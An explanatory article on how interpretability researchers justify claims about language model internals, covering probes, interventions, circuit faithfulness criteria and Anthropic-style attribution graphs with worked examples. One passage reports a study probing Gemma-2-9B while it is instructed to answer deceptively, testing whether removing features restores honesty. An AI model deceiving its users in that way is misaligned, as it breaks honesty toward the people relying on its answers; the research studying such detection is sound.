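# Evidence standards for interpretability methods as explanations of language model behaviour

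## What it means to explain a language model from the inside

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains the behaviour of a neural network by describing the computation inside it. Its main subject today is the large language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what a model does. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so researchers have to work backwards from the numbers to an explanation that a person can follow.

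Studying a model's internals is useful even when its outputs can be tested. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that two models can give identical outputs while one relies on a robust method and the other on a shortcut that breaks in new conditions. An accurate description of the internals could tell the two apart. Establishing that a description is accurate is harder, and how to do so depends largely on what exactly it claims.

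### From tokens to a prediction

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) uses the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" to study how models recall facts. A competent model continues it with "German".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI that interpretability researchers still study, has 12 layers. Every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice:

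stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Each layer adds to the stream, so its final value is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers added. Researchers can therefore ask how much one part contributed.

Attention moves information between positions. In the Merkel prompt, the model makes its prediction at the last word, "is", so attention has to carry information about Merkel there from her name. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, and researchers credit it with much of the recall of facts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an idealised case in which one strong connection inside an MLP links a unit that is active for "Golden Gate Bridge" to a unit for "in San Francisco". After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the last position into logits, one score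 for every token in its vocabulary, which it then turns into probabilities.

Hochman and colleagues summarise earlier studies as describing fact recall in three stages. Early attention layers gather the pieces of a person's name into its last token, MLP layers then add facts about the person at that token, and later attention layers move the relevant fact to the end of the prompt.

### Superposition, features and circuits

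Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time mostly fails. A neuron is a single unit whose activity is one number, and a typical one responds to several concepts with no evident connection. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), from researchers at the AI company Anthropic, offered superposition as an explanation. In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions share neurons.

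*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates superposition with three colours in two dimensions. Suppose that red, green and blue point 120 degrees apart on a flat sheet. Projecting the activation onto the red direction measures red. Pure red gives 1, while pure green gives a false reading of −1/2, which the network can remove with ReLU, a simple operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets three colours fit into two neurons, with each neuron responding to more than one colour. When red and green are active together, however, each reads only 1/2, so the scheme works best when few concepts are active at a time.

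Superposition is still a hypothesis for large models. Barez and colleagues note that a neuron can respond to a mix of concepts even in a network with room for one neuron per concept, so mixed responses alone do not prove superposition.

Researchers now work mostly with features, which are directions or units in a model's activity that respond to a recognisable concept or pattern. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) compares a feature to a slider that attention and MLP layers move up or down as a token passes through the model. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. A circuit is a set of internal parts, and the connections between them, that researchers say produces a behaviour. The parts may be attention heads (the separate units of an attention module),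 MLP layers or single features. Attribution graphs, for example, map the influences among features for one prompt and one output token.

### Four claims about one prompt

A researcher who says she has found "German" inside the model on the Merkel prompt could be making any of four claims. She might mean that the activations contain information about Merkel's language, or that changing some part of the model changes the output. She might be making a more ambitious claim about mechanism, that these parts together compute the answer in a particular way. Or she might mean that she knows why the model produced "German" on this occasion, which is a claim about a decision. These claims need different evidence, but papers easily shift between them.

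Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such claims using a three-level hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. At the first level, association, the claim is that A and B occur together. At the second, intervention, the claim is that changing A changes B, on average over some set of cases. At the third, the counterfactual, the claim is that B would have been different in one case that has already happened if A had been different. Evidence from one level does not establish a claim at a higher level.

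To show that information is present in a model's activations, a researcher only needs to find an association. The researcher collects activations at "Merkel" and at many other people's names, then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict each person's mother tongue from them. If the probe does well on new names, the activations contain information that predicts mother tongue. That information may actually be about nationality, which correlates with language, and the model may not use it. Joshi and colleagues cite the example of BERT, an older language model. Probes could identify parts of speech from its activations with over 97% accuracy, yet when other researchers removed the information that such probes rely on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

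Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They studied a probe that separates true from false statements inside Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, when the model is instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder by alignment with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False output was to each feature. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, the difference narrowed, with 12% flipped for features high on both lists and 8.5% for those high only for the probe.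 The probe-only features therefore had some effect, and the study covers one model on one task, but a feature's alignment with the probe was a poor guide to its effect on the model's answers.

Showing that part of a model affects its output requires an intervention. Hochman and colleagues run the model on a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", and save the activations at the name. They then pass Merkel's vector through only some of the layers and fill the skipped layers with the saved Gates activations. In their example, sending Merkel's starting vector straight to layer 5 produces "English", the answer for Gates. Sending it to layer 4 preserves "German", and the search can then jump from layer 4 to layer 8. Layers count as unnecessary for that path if filling them with the Gates activations leaves the answer unchanged.

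An effect can be real and still easy to misdescribe. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, a check on 800 statements found that removing features changed 86 answers from True to False and 4 the other way. The removal had pushed the answers towards "False", whether or not "False" was correct, rather than making a deceptive model honest. As controls, Barez and colleagues recommend comparing any removal with the removal of random parts of the same size, and measuring the intervention's effect on unrelated behaviours.

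Identifying a mechanism takes more work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the task into breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. For the Merkel prompt, a description might be that certain layers add information about her language at the name's position, and attention then copies it to the end of the prompt. If that is right, putting Gates's activations into those layers should make the model answer "English", rather than just any wrong answer.

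More than one explanation can pass the same test. For most facts that Hochman and colleagues tested in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they found at least one alternative set of layers that was enough to retrieve the fact. These alternatives were longer and lay deeper than the path the model uses without intervention. Finding one working path therefore doesn't show that it is the only one. Joshi and colleagues call this a problem of identification, meaning that the evidence is of the right kind but several explanations fit it equally well. To single out one explanation, a researcher needs a further assumption, called an identification assumption, and ought to state it.

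A claim about a model's decision is a counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have output if layer 5 had held its activation from "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's three-step method answers this by inferring the background conditions that produced the actual run, changing the one activation, and computing the new output with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary activation swapping performs only the second step.

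A fair reply is that a transformer's logits follow exactly from its prompt and weights, so a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation altered and everything else known. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when swapping and true counterfactuals coincide. Redundancy is a harder problem. Layers 4 and 8 might produce "German" in the actual run even though a deeper path would have supplied it without them. The output would then have been the same without the layers that produced it. An explanation of the decision therefore has to specify what else stays fixed, which the bare statement "these layers caused the answer" does not do.

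In a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half (53.5%) were worded so that a reader could take them as making a higher-level claim than the evidence supported. For example, a paper might say that a model "encodes" something based on a probe. The figure is rough because language models annotated the claims, with humans checking some of the annotations, and hedged claims counted the same as unhedged ones. The share falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are treated as harmless. The audit measured wording, so a paper that overstates its findings may still have sound results.

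In a 2025 essay, Neel Nanda and co-authors propose an alternative to stricter causal language, which is to judge interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success carries over to new conditions only if the method has found something that still holds there. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that failed when the data changed. The practical standard seems enough to support a claim that an intervention is useful. It gives weaker support to a claim about why a model did something, because a tool can help its users even when its explanations are wrong.

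### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a hypothetical system that explains a model's answers by highlighting text. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights have no connection to how the model reached its answer.

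Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off with a persuasive but false account of the reasons than with no account. On the Merkel prompt, it is plausible that the model goes from "Merkel" to "Chancellor of Germany" to "German", but it could equally have learned a direct link from the name to the language. Asking people which explanation sounds better can't settle this. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings have no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who need an explanation don't already know how the model works and so can't judge whether the explanation is accurate.

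They also argue for asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input where it doesn't match the model.

### Measuring a circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed three quantitative criteria for evaluating their explanation of how GPT-2 small completes sentences with the right name. Let M be the full model and C the circuit. To run C alone, they knock out every part outside it by replacing that part's output with its average over a set of reference sentences. They use the average rather than zero because later parts may rely on a typical level of input. Let F be a performance score averaged over many prompts. For prompts like the one about Merkel, F could be the logit of the right language minus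 the logit of a wrong one.

One definition calls a circuit C faithful to a model M if C alone performs about as well as M, meaning that |F(M) − F(C)| is small, where F measures performance. This definition is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's because it compares outputs and not the steps that lead to them.

In a toy example from Wang and colleagues, a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, which run side by side, and either one is enough to produce the right answer. C₁ alone therefore scores perfectly on faithfulness, even though it is only half of what the model uses. The completeness criterion detects this omission by requiring the circuit C and the full model M to perform similarly when the same parts are knocked out of both. Formally, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of parts in the circuit, where F measures task performance and "∖K" means "with K knocked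 out". If C₁ is the proposed circuit and all of it is knocked out, the empty circuit fails, while the model still answers correctly using C₂. Testing every K is impractical because the number of possible sets doubles with each added part, so researchers test a sample.

Minimality requires that a circuit contain no unnecessary parts. For each part v, there must be some set K of other parts such that knocking out v on top of K changes F a great deal. The definition includes K because one part can be redundant while others are intact. In the toy model, removing one part of C₁ destroys the behaviour if C₂ has already been knocked out, but does nothing if C₂ is intact. If parts were only removed one at a time, every part would look useless.

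### One prompt or a behaviour in general

All three criteria use averages over a collection of prompts, so an explanation can score well and still be wrong about any single prompt. An explanation can also be right about one prompt and score poorly on average. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish research that asks why a model made a particular decision from research that asks how it solves a general class of problems. Barez and colleagues find the same split among circuit studies, some of which look for a circuit that reproduces a capability across a dataset, while others trace features on a single query. A circuit for the Merkel prompt might not cover anyone else's mother tongue, since Hochman and colleagues find that each fact draws on its own subset of layers.

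A dataset contains only some examples of a behaviour, and a circuit's score can depend heavily on which examples the researcher picks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched GPT-2 for name-completion circuits on one type of sentence and scored them on that type and others, keeping 5% of the model's connections. With one search method, a circuit found on plain two-person sentences scored 0.07 for faithfulness on such sentences, −0.41 on sentences with filler text and −0.62 on sentences with three people. These circuits scored poorly even on the type of sentence used to find them, which limits what one can conclude from the drop. Oddly, the circuit found on sentences with filler text scored higher on the plain sentences (0.33) than on those with filler (0.18).

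An explanation that holds for one model may not hold for another. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) knocked out attention and MLP outputs in several model families to see which of them factual recall depended on. Recall depended mainly on the MLP layers in GPT-2 XL but mainly on attention in Qwen-2.5-14B. Neither the size of the MLP layers nor the number or type of attention heads consistently explained the difference.

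## How an attribution graph is made: the Dallas and Austin prompt

Anthropic's interpretability team described the current method of making attribution graphs in two papers published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build the graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

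One of their examples is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". As with Merkel's mother tongue, we can't tell from the output whether the model went from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or used a memorised shortcut straight from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Getting from the prompt to the published diagram takes both calculation and human judgement, and the diagram doesn't show which parts came from each.

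### Training the transcoder

The MLP layers are the first obstacle to tracing computations through Haiku, because their neurons tend to respond to unrelated concepts and the effect of one input on a neuron depends on its other inputs. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers using features that are easier to interpret. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it stands in for the MLP's computation. In the cross-layer version, each feature responds to the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

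Write x(ℓ) for the residual stream at layer ℓ. An encoder matrix E(ℓ) turns it into feature activations:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

Each row of E(ℓ) is the direction to which one feature responds. Multiplying that row by the stream gives a number that is large when the stream points strongly in that direction. JumpReLU keeps the number if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero, so most features are inactive on any given token. Decoder matrices then turn the active features into a prediction, ŷ(ℓ), of the MLP's output:

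ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

The matrix D(2→ℓ), for example, holds what each layer-2 feature adds to the MLP output at layer ℓ.

Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to reduce the sum of two losses. With y(ℓ) as the real MLP output, they are:

reconstruction loss = sum over layers of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

sparsity loss = λ × sum over features of tanh( c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ )

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i, and dᵢ is all of its decoder vectors joined end to end. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the sparsity loss approximates the number of active features. Because the formula includes the length of dᵢ, training can't lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoder vectors to compensate.

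The reconstruction loss favours using many features while the sparsity loss favours using few, and researchers set the balance by choosing λ, c and the total number of features. Ameisen and colleagues generally aimed for active features per token in the low hundreds, because early trials suggested that this range gave interpretable graphs. Their preference for interpretable graphs therefore shaped the features before anyone had chosen a prompt. For Haiku, they also raised the sparsity penalty as they made the transcoder larger.

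The largest Haiku transcoder has 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens of text. On average, 235 of its features are active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so its features do not capture a substantial part of the MLP activity. The team also trained transcoders on an 18-layer research model. The largest of these had 10 million features, with 88 active per token and an error of about 11.5%.

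Almost all the computation happens at this stage, because one transcoder can be reused for any number of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a transcoder with 2 million features for Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take roughly 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. Academic groups can manage the smaller sizes. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, in 17 hours on eight H100s. Storage was also a problem because the saved activations would have filled about 20 terabytes. Compression cut that to around 4.

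### Building a replacement model

The replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP output, while attention works as it does in the original. In the 18-layer model, the replacement and the original ranked the same next token first on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The researchers made this test harder by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

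Small errors grow as they pass through the layers. An imperfect output at layer 3 changes the input to the features at layer 4, and the transcoder was trained only on activations from the original model. The replacement model agrees with the original on half of the difficult tokens, which suggests that the features capture a good deal of the computation. But it often gives a different answer, so it can't directly explain the original's.

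For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the Dallas prompt and record the gap between each real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, at every layer and token position. They add each gap back as a fixed quantity, which becomes an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws from every other, and the scaling factors that the model uses to normalise its activations. Both keep their values from the original run.

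The local replacement model matches Haiku's activations and logits on this prompt exactly because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right. A badly trained transcoder would match just as exactly, with larger error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to approximating a curve near one point, where the approximation agrees with the curve at that point but can differ from it elsewhere.

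Freezing attention makes the remaining links between features linear, which allows exact attribution. But it also means the graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt, but not why attention moved it there.

### Computing the edges

The graph for the Dallas prompt has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error nodes and the possible outputs. An edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

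A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source. The linear weight w(s→t) is the amount by which the target's input rises for each unit of that activation. It adds up every route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder, whether through the residual stream alone or through frozen attention heads. If a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and a linear weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, the edge between them weighs 2. A negative weight means that the source suppresses the target.

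The edges entering a feature add up to its whole input before the JumpReLU threshold. Part of that input usually comes from error nodes, which have no incoming edges, so that part can't be traced further back. By default, the graph shows only active features. If another feature has suppressed one, a researcher has to suspect this and add the suppressed feature by hand.

A person also chooses what the graph should explain. The usual target is the logit of one token, such as "Austin". To explain why a model favoured "Austin" over "Houston", researchers can instead trace the difference between the two logits. A feature that raises both logits equally would matter only in the graph for "Austin" alone. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), the target is the score of a probe inside the model.

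### A toy graph

The number of edges can reach the millions even for a short prompt, so researchers need a measure of which nodes matter. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight, then rescale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. In an invented graph with very few nodes, suppose that this gives the following shares:

- The output "Austin" receives 0.5 from a Texas feature, 0.3 from a "capital" feature and 0.2 from an error node.
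- The Texas feature receives 0.75 from the token "Dallas" and 0.25 from another error node.
- The "capital" feature receives everything from the token "capital".

Let A now stand for the matrix of all these shares. It records influence over one step. Multiplying A by itself gives influence over two steps, so the entry in A² from "Dallas" to "Austin" is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Adding up paths of every length gives the influence matrix,

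B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The toy graph has no path longer than two steps, so A³ and all later terms are zero. The influence of each node on "Austin" is then:

| Node | In one step | In two steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "capital" feature | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Error node feeding "Austin" | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Token "Dallas" | 0 | 0.5 × 0.75 | 0.375 |
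| Token "capital" | 0 | 0.3 × 1 | 0.3 |
| Error node feeding Texas | 0 | 0.5 × 0.25 | 0.125 |

Features only pass influence along, so all influence starts at a token or an error node. The two tokens account for 0.375 + 0.3 = 0.675 of the influence, and the two error nodes account for 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.325. The replacement score is the share that starts at tokens, which is 0.675 here.

Researchers also report a completeness score, which is more lenient. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) defines it as the share of incoming edges that come from explained nodes, weighted by influence on the output. In the toy graph, "Austin" gets 0.8 of its direct input from features, Texas gets 0.75 from a token, and "capital" gets all of its input from a token. The weights are 1 for "Austin", 0.5 for Texas and 0.3 for "capital", so the score is (0.8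 + 0.375 + 0.3) / 1.8, or about 0.82.

The scores can differ widely on a real prompt. For "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. Nearly the same share of direct inputs was explained, but far fewer paths ran unbroken from the prompt to the answer. Paths are longer with per-layer transcoders, averaging 3.7 steps against 2.3, so there are more points where error can enter.

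The replacement score is calculated from absolute values, so a path that suppresses "Austin" counts as much as one that promotes it. A score of 0.675 therefore doesn't mean that the tokens supplied 67.5% of the logit for "Austin". The score also takes no account of what the features represent, so it would be the same if a researcher labelled the Texas feature "cattle".

### Pruning

By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the total influence on the output. They then keep the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence left in the graph. This typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold. When they score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as error.

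Pruning a graph can make it simpler but less accurate. If a researcher prunes the "capital" feature from the toy graph, its 0.3 counts as error, and the replacement score falls from 0.675 to 0.375. The remaining chain runs from Dallas through Texas to Austin, but it doesn't explain why the model named a capital city instead of, say, Houston.

Ameisen and colleagues show the cost on a prompt that asks the 18-layer model to complete an acronym:

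| Share of influence kept when pruning nodes | Completeness score | Nodes left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.80 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 27 |

They call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand, to keep the important paths while leaving a graph that a person could read. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses different settings. It first limits each graph to its 4,096 most influential features, then keeps 80% of the node influence and 95% of the edge influence. Someone comparing two published graphs needs to know the settings for each, since a feature might be missing from one only because the cut-off was stricter.

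### Labelling features and merging them

At this point the nodes have numbers but no labels. To label a feature, researchers read passages in which it is active, check which output tokens it promotes, and look at its neighbours in the graph. Features near the input often respond to a particular word and features near the output often promote one, while those in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatically generated labels but found human ones more reliable.

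Human labels are sometimes wrong too. When the team checked features against every two-digit addition problem, they found they had mislabelled several by relying on text examples. Features that promote a word are especially easy to mislabel, because the text in which they are active may not contain the word yet. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes an automatic labeller that also uses the tokens a feature promotes, which makes it better at recognising these "say X" features.

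Next, a researcher merges features into supernodes, partly because a transcoder often spreads a single idea over many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. On the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. The researchers treat the three as one because the acronym depends only on the word beginning with D.

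The same features might belong in separate groups on another prompt, so the grouping depends on what the researcher thinks the features are doing. For a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, researchers included in the "Michael Jordan" supernode a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name, because it seemed to play the relevant role there. They also tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

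For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues formed supernodes such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". In their diagram, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", and "capital" promotes "say a capital". Both paths then lead through "say Austin" to the output. The researchers conclude that Haiku reasons in two steps here and also uses a shortcut in parallel.

Nobody measured how much of the behaviour this final diagram accounts for. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score such diagrams, because the diagrams often leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as a feature for "this is a maths problem". A good completeness score for the full graph therefore doesn't show that the few boxes most readers see are also complete.

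In a rare measurement, Birardi and Paulo scored a diagram for the same prompt in a different model, Gemma-2-2B. A person had sorted the diagram's 21 features into five groups. The diagram scored 0.70 for completeness but only 0.30 for replacement, so less than a third of the influence ran from the prompt to the answer through its features.

### Automatic grouping

Experienced researchers need about two hours to read one graph by hand, so they cannot study thousands of prompts this way. Birardi and Paulo automate the labelling and grouping of features. A language model picks out the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five related sentences, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Their program records where each feature is active in these sentences, then uses fixed rules to give the feature a role and a name.

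The program labelled one feature "say capital". In the other sentences, this feature was active on "the", "as" and "is", each time shortly before "capital". In the Dallas prompt alone, it looked like a detector for the word "is", because it was active on that word at the end of the prompt.

The program placed 458 of the Gemma graph's 1,182 features in eight groups, which scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement. These groups were likely to score somewhat better than the human diagram because they included over twenty times as many features. When the researchers used the groups to push the model towards answering "Austin" on prompts about other states, the two versions worked about equally well, succeeding on 40 and 38 of 49 states.

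The groups also differ. The human diagram has a group for prepositions followed by a place name, which the program's version lacks. The program has separate groups for "Dallas" and "say Texas". So two reasonable procedures grouped the same graph differently. Automation makes the grouping repeatable, and anyone can inspect the rules, but Birardi and Paulo still had to choose the roles and the thresholds.

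### Circuit tracing outside Anthropic

Haiku's weights are private, so outsiders can't rebuild its Dallas graph, but they can apply the method to open models. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free software library and a web interface on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring model features. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the library in *circuit-tracer*. It handles models of up to 14 billion parameters and needs only a prompt to produce a graph. The researchers repeated the Dallas example in Gemma-2-2B with a transcoder of 2.5 million features and again found Texas features between Dallas and Austin. Labelling and grouping remained, in their words, "highly manual".

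In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint report on this work. By then, several groups had written their own versions of the software, and people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. The replications reproduced many of the original findings, though some parts were uninterpretable or missing. In many cases, error nodes were so common that they blocked the important paths. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested the method on how GPT-2 judges which of two numbers is greater, a mechanism that other researchers had already studied. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports that the transcoder found interesting structure, but also signs that it may break up a computation differently from other methods.

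Replication on other models shows that the method is usable and that a Texas step isn't unique to Haiku. But these studies all use transcoders, so a distortion from transcoders could appear in every one of them.

### Transcoder features and neurons

Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with an alternative that takes less compute: using the model's own neurons and ignoring the weakly active ones. Transcoders did clearly better on every measure the team tried, though the team expected neuron graphs to be useful too. Later work has made neurons look more competitive. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do, and traced circuits directly through them.

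In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) reported that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. They counted a feature as a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 to those of the same neuron. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

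Across 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were a minority of the dictionary but very active. In the late layers of the smallest Gemma model, they made up 5.9% of the features and 57.9% of the activations. In the largest, the shares were 37.1% and 82.8%. Neuron features accounted for at least 40% of the late-layer nodes in attribution graphs for every transcoder but one, where the share was about 38%. They were much rarer in early layers.

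Neuron features were also more stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting values. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared in the second transcoder, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 reappeared, and a little under half were neuron features. If most of a transcoder's features depend on the random starting values, a graph built from them might contain different nodes after the transcoder is retrained, even though the language model hasn't changed.

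Shabalin and Piotrowski's most important result for attribution graphs is that the replacement that best reconstructs an MLP's activations may not best preserve the model's predictions. They kept only the MLP's most active neurons and trained a single linear correction to the output. The corrected neurons reconstructed activations much less accurately than transcoders did but preserved predictions better, as measured by KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders capture improves reconstruction without affecting what the model does.

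The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because training for the correction rewarded low KL divergence directly and standard transcoder training doesn't. Without the correction, the neurons did badly on both measures. But other experiments also suggest that good reconstruction is an unreliable guide. In the 2025 joint report, adding a direct linear connection to per-layer transcoders reduced reconstruction error without improving replacement scores. In GPT-2, further training cut the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20 and barely changed reconstruction, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. The 21.7% error for Haiku therefore doesn't show how much of the missing activity matters to its answers.

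Transcoders still have some advantages over neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a transcoder feature that was most active on exactly the phrase being tested for 75.6% of two-word phrases, compared with close to 0% for neurons. Their results may not apply to the Dallas graph, since nearly all of them concern per-layer transcoders. In a preliminary check of two small cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a hint that the cross-layer connections don't match the original computation. If this were also true at Haiku's scale, it would be a problem for Haiku's graphs.

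### The graph as a hypothesis

Ameisen and colleagues give an example of how cross-layer connections could mislead. The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Some of them also activate a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The cross-layer transcoder replaces the whole chain with features at layer 1. Its graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the mechanism if the model builds up the answer over several layers.

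The same could be true of the single step from "Dallas" to "Texas". The graph also covers only one run. Contributors to the joint report call attribution graphs "execution traces", which can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin without showing how it stores state capitals in general.

For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues treat the graph as a hypothesis about Haiku, and they fixed their labels and groups before testing it. If the answer depends on a Texas step, then suppressing the Texas features and activating California features in their place should change "Austin" to "Sacramento", which we wouldn't expect from a pure shortcut. This intervention did produce "Sacramento" in Haiku.

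## Testing a graph by intervention: the sum 36 + 59

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, so researchers check it by changing something inside the original model and comparing the result with what the graph implies. Arithmetic suits this kind of test because researchers can run the model on every sum in a range and see exactly when a feature is active, whereas samples of ordinary text cover only some cases. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with "95". They recorded each feature's activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On a square plot with one number along each side, a feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" appears as a regular grid of dots.

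### Parallel paths to 95

According to the graph, Haiku estimates the size of the answer and works out its last digit separately. On the size path, features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which feeds features for a sum near 92. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature that is active when the two occur together, and that feature promotes sums ending in 5. A path of intermediate precision runs alongside these two, and the paths meet close to the output. If "near 92" covers 88 to 97, for instance, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

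The features that respond to pairs of numbers are "lookup table" features, since Haiku seems to have memorised the addition table for single digits. Ameisen and colleagues give a reason why it needs them. A feature's input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers:

h(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + constant

It follows that

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" that adds a separate contribution from each digit would have to exceed its threshold on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so the feature would also exceed its threshold on at least one of them, even though neither sums to 5. A single step therefore cannot lead from separate digits to a general sum, and the lookup features provide the intermediate step.

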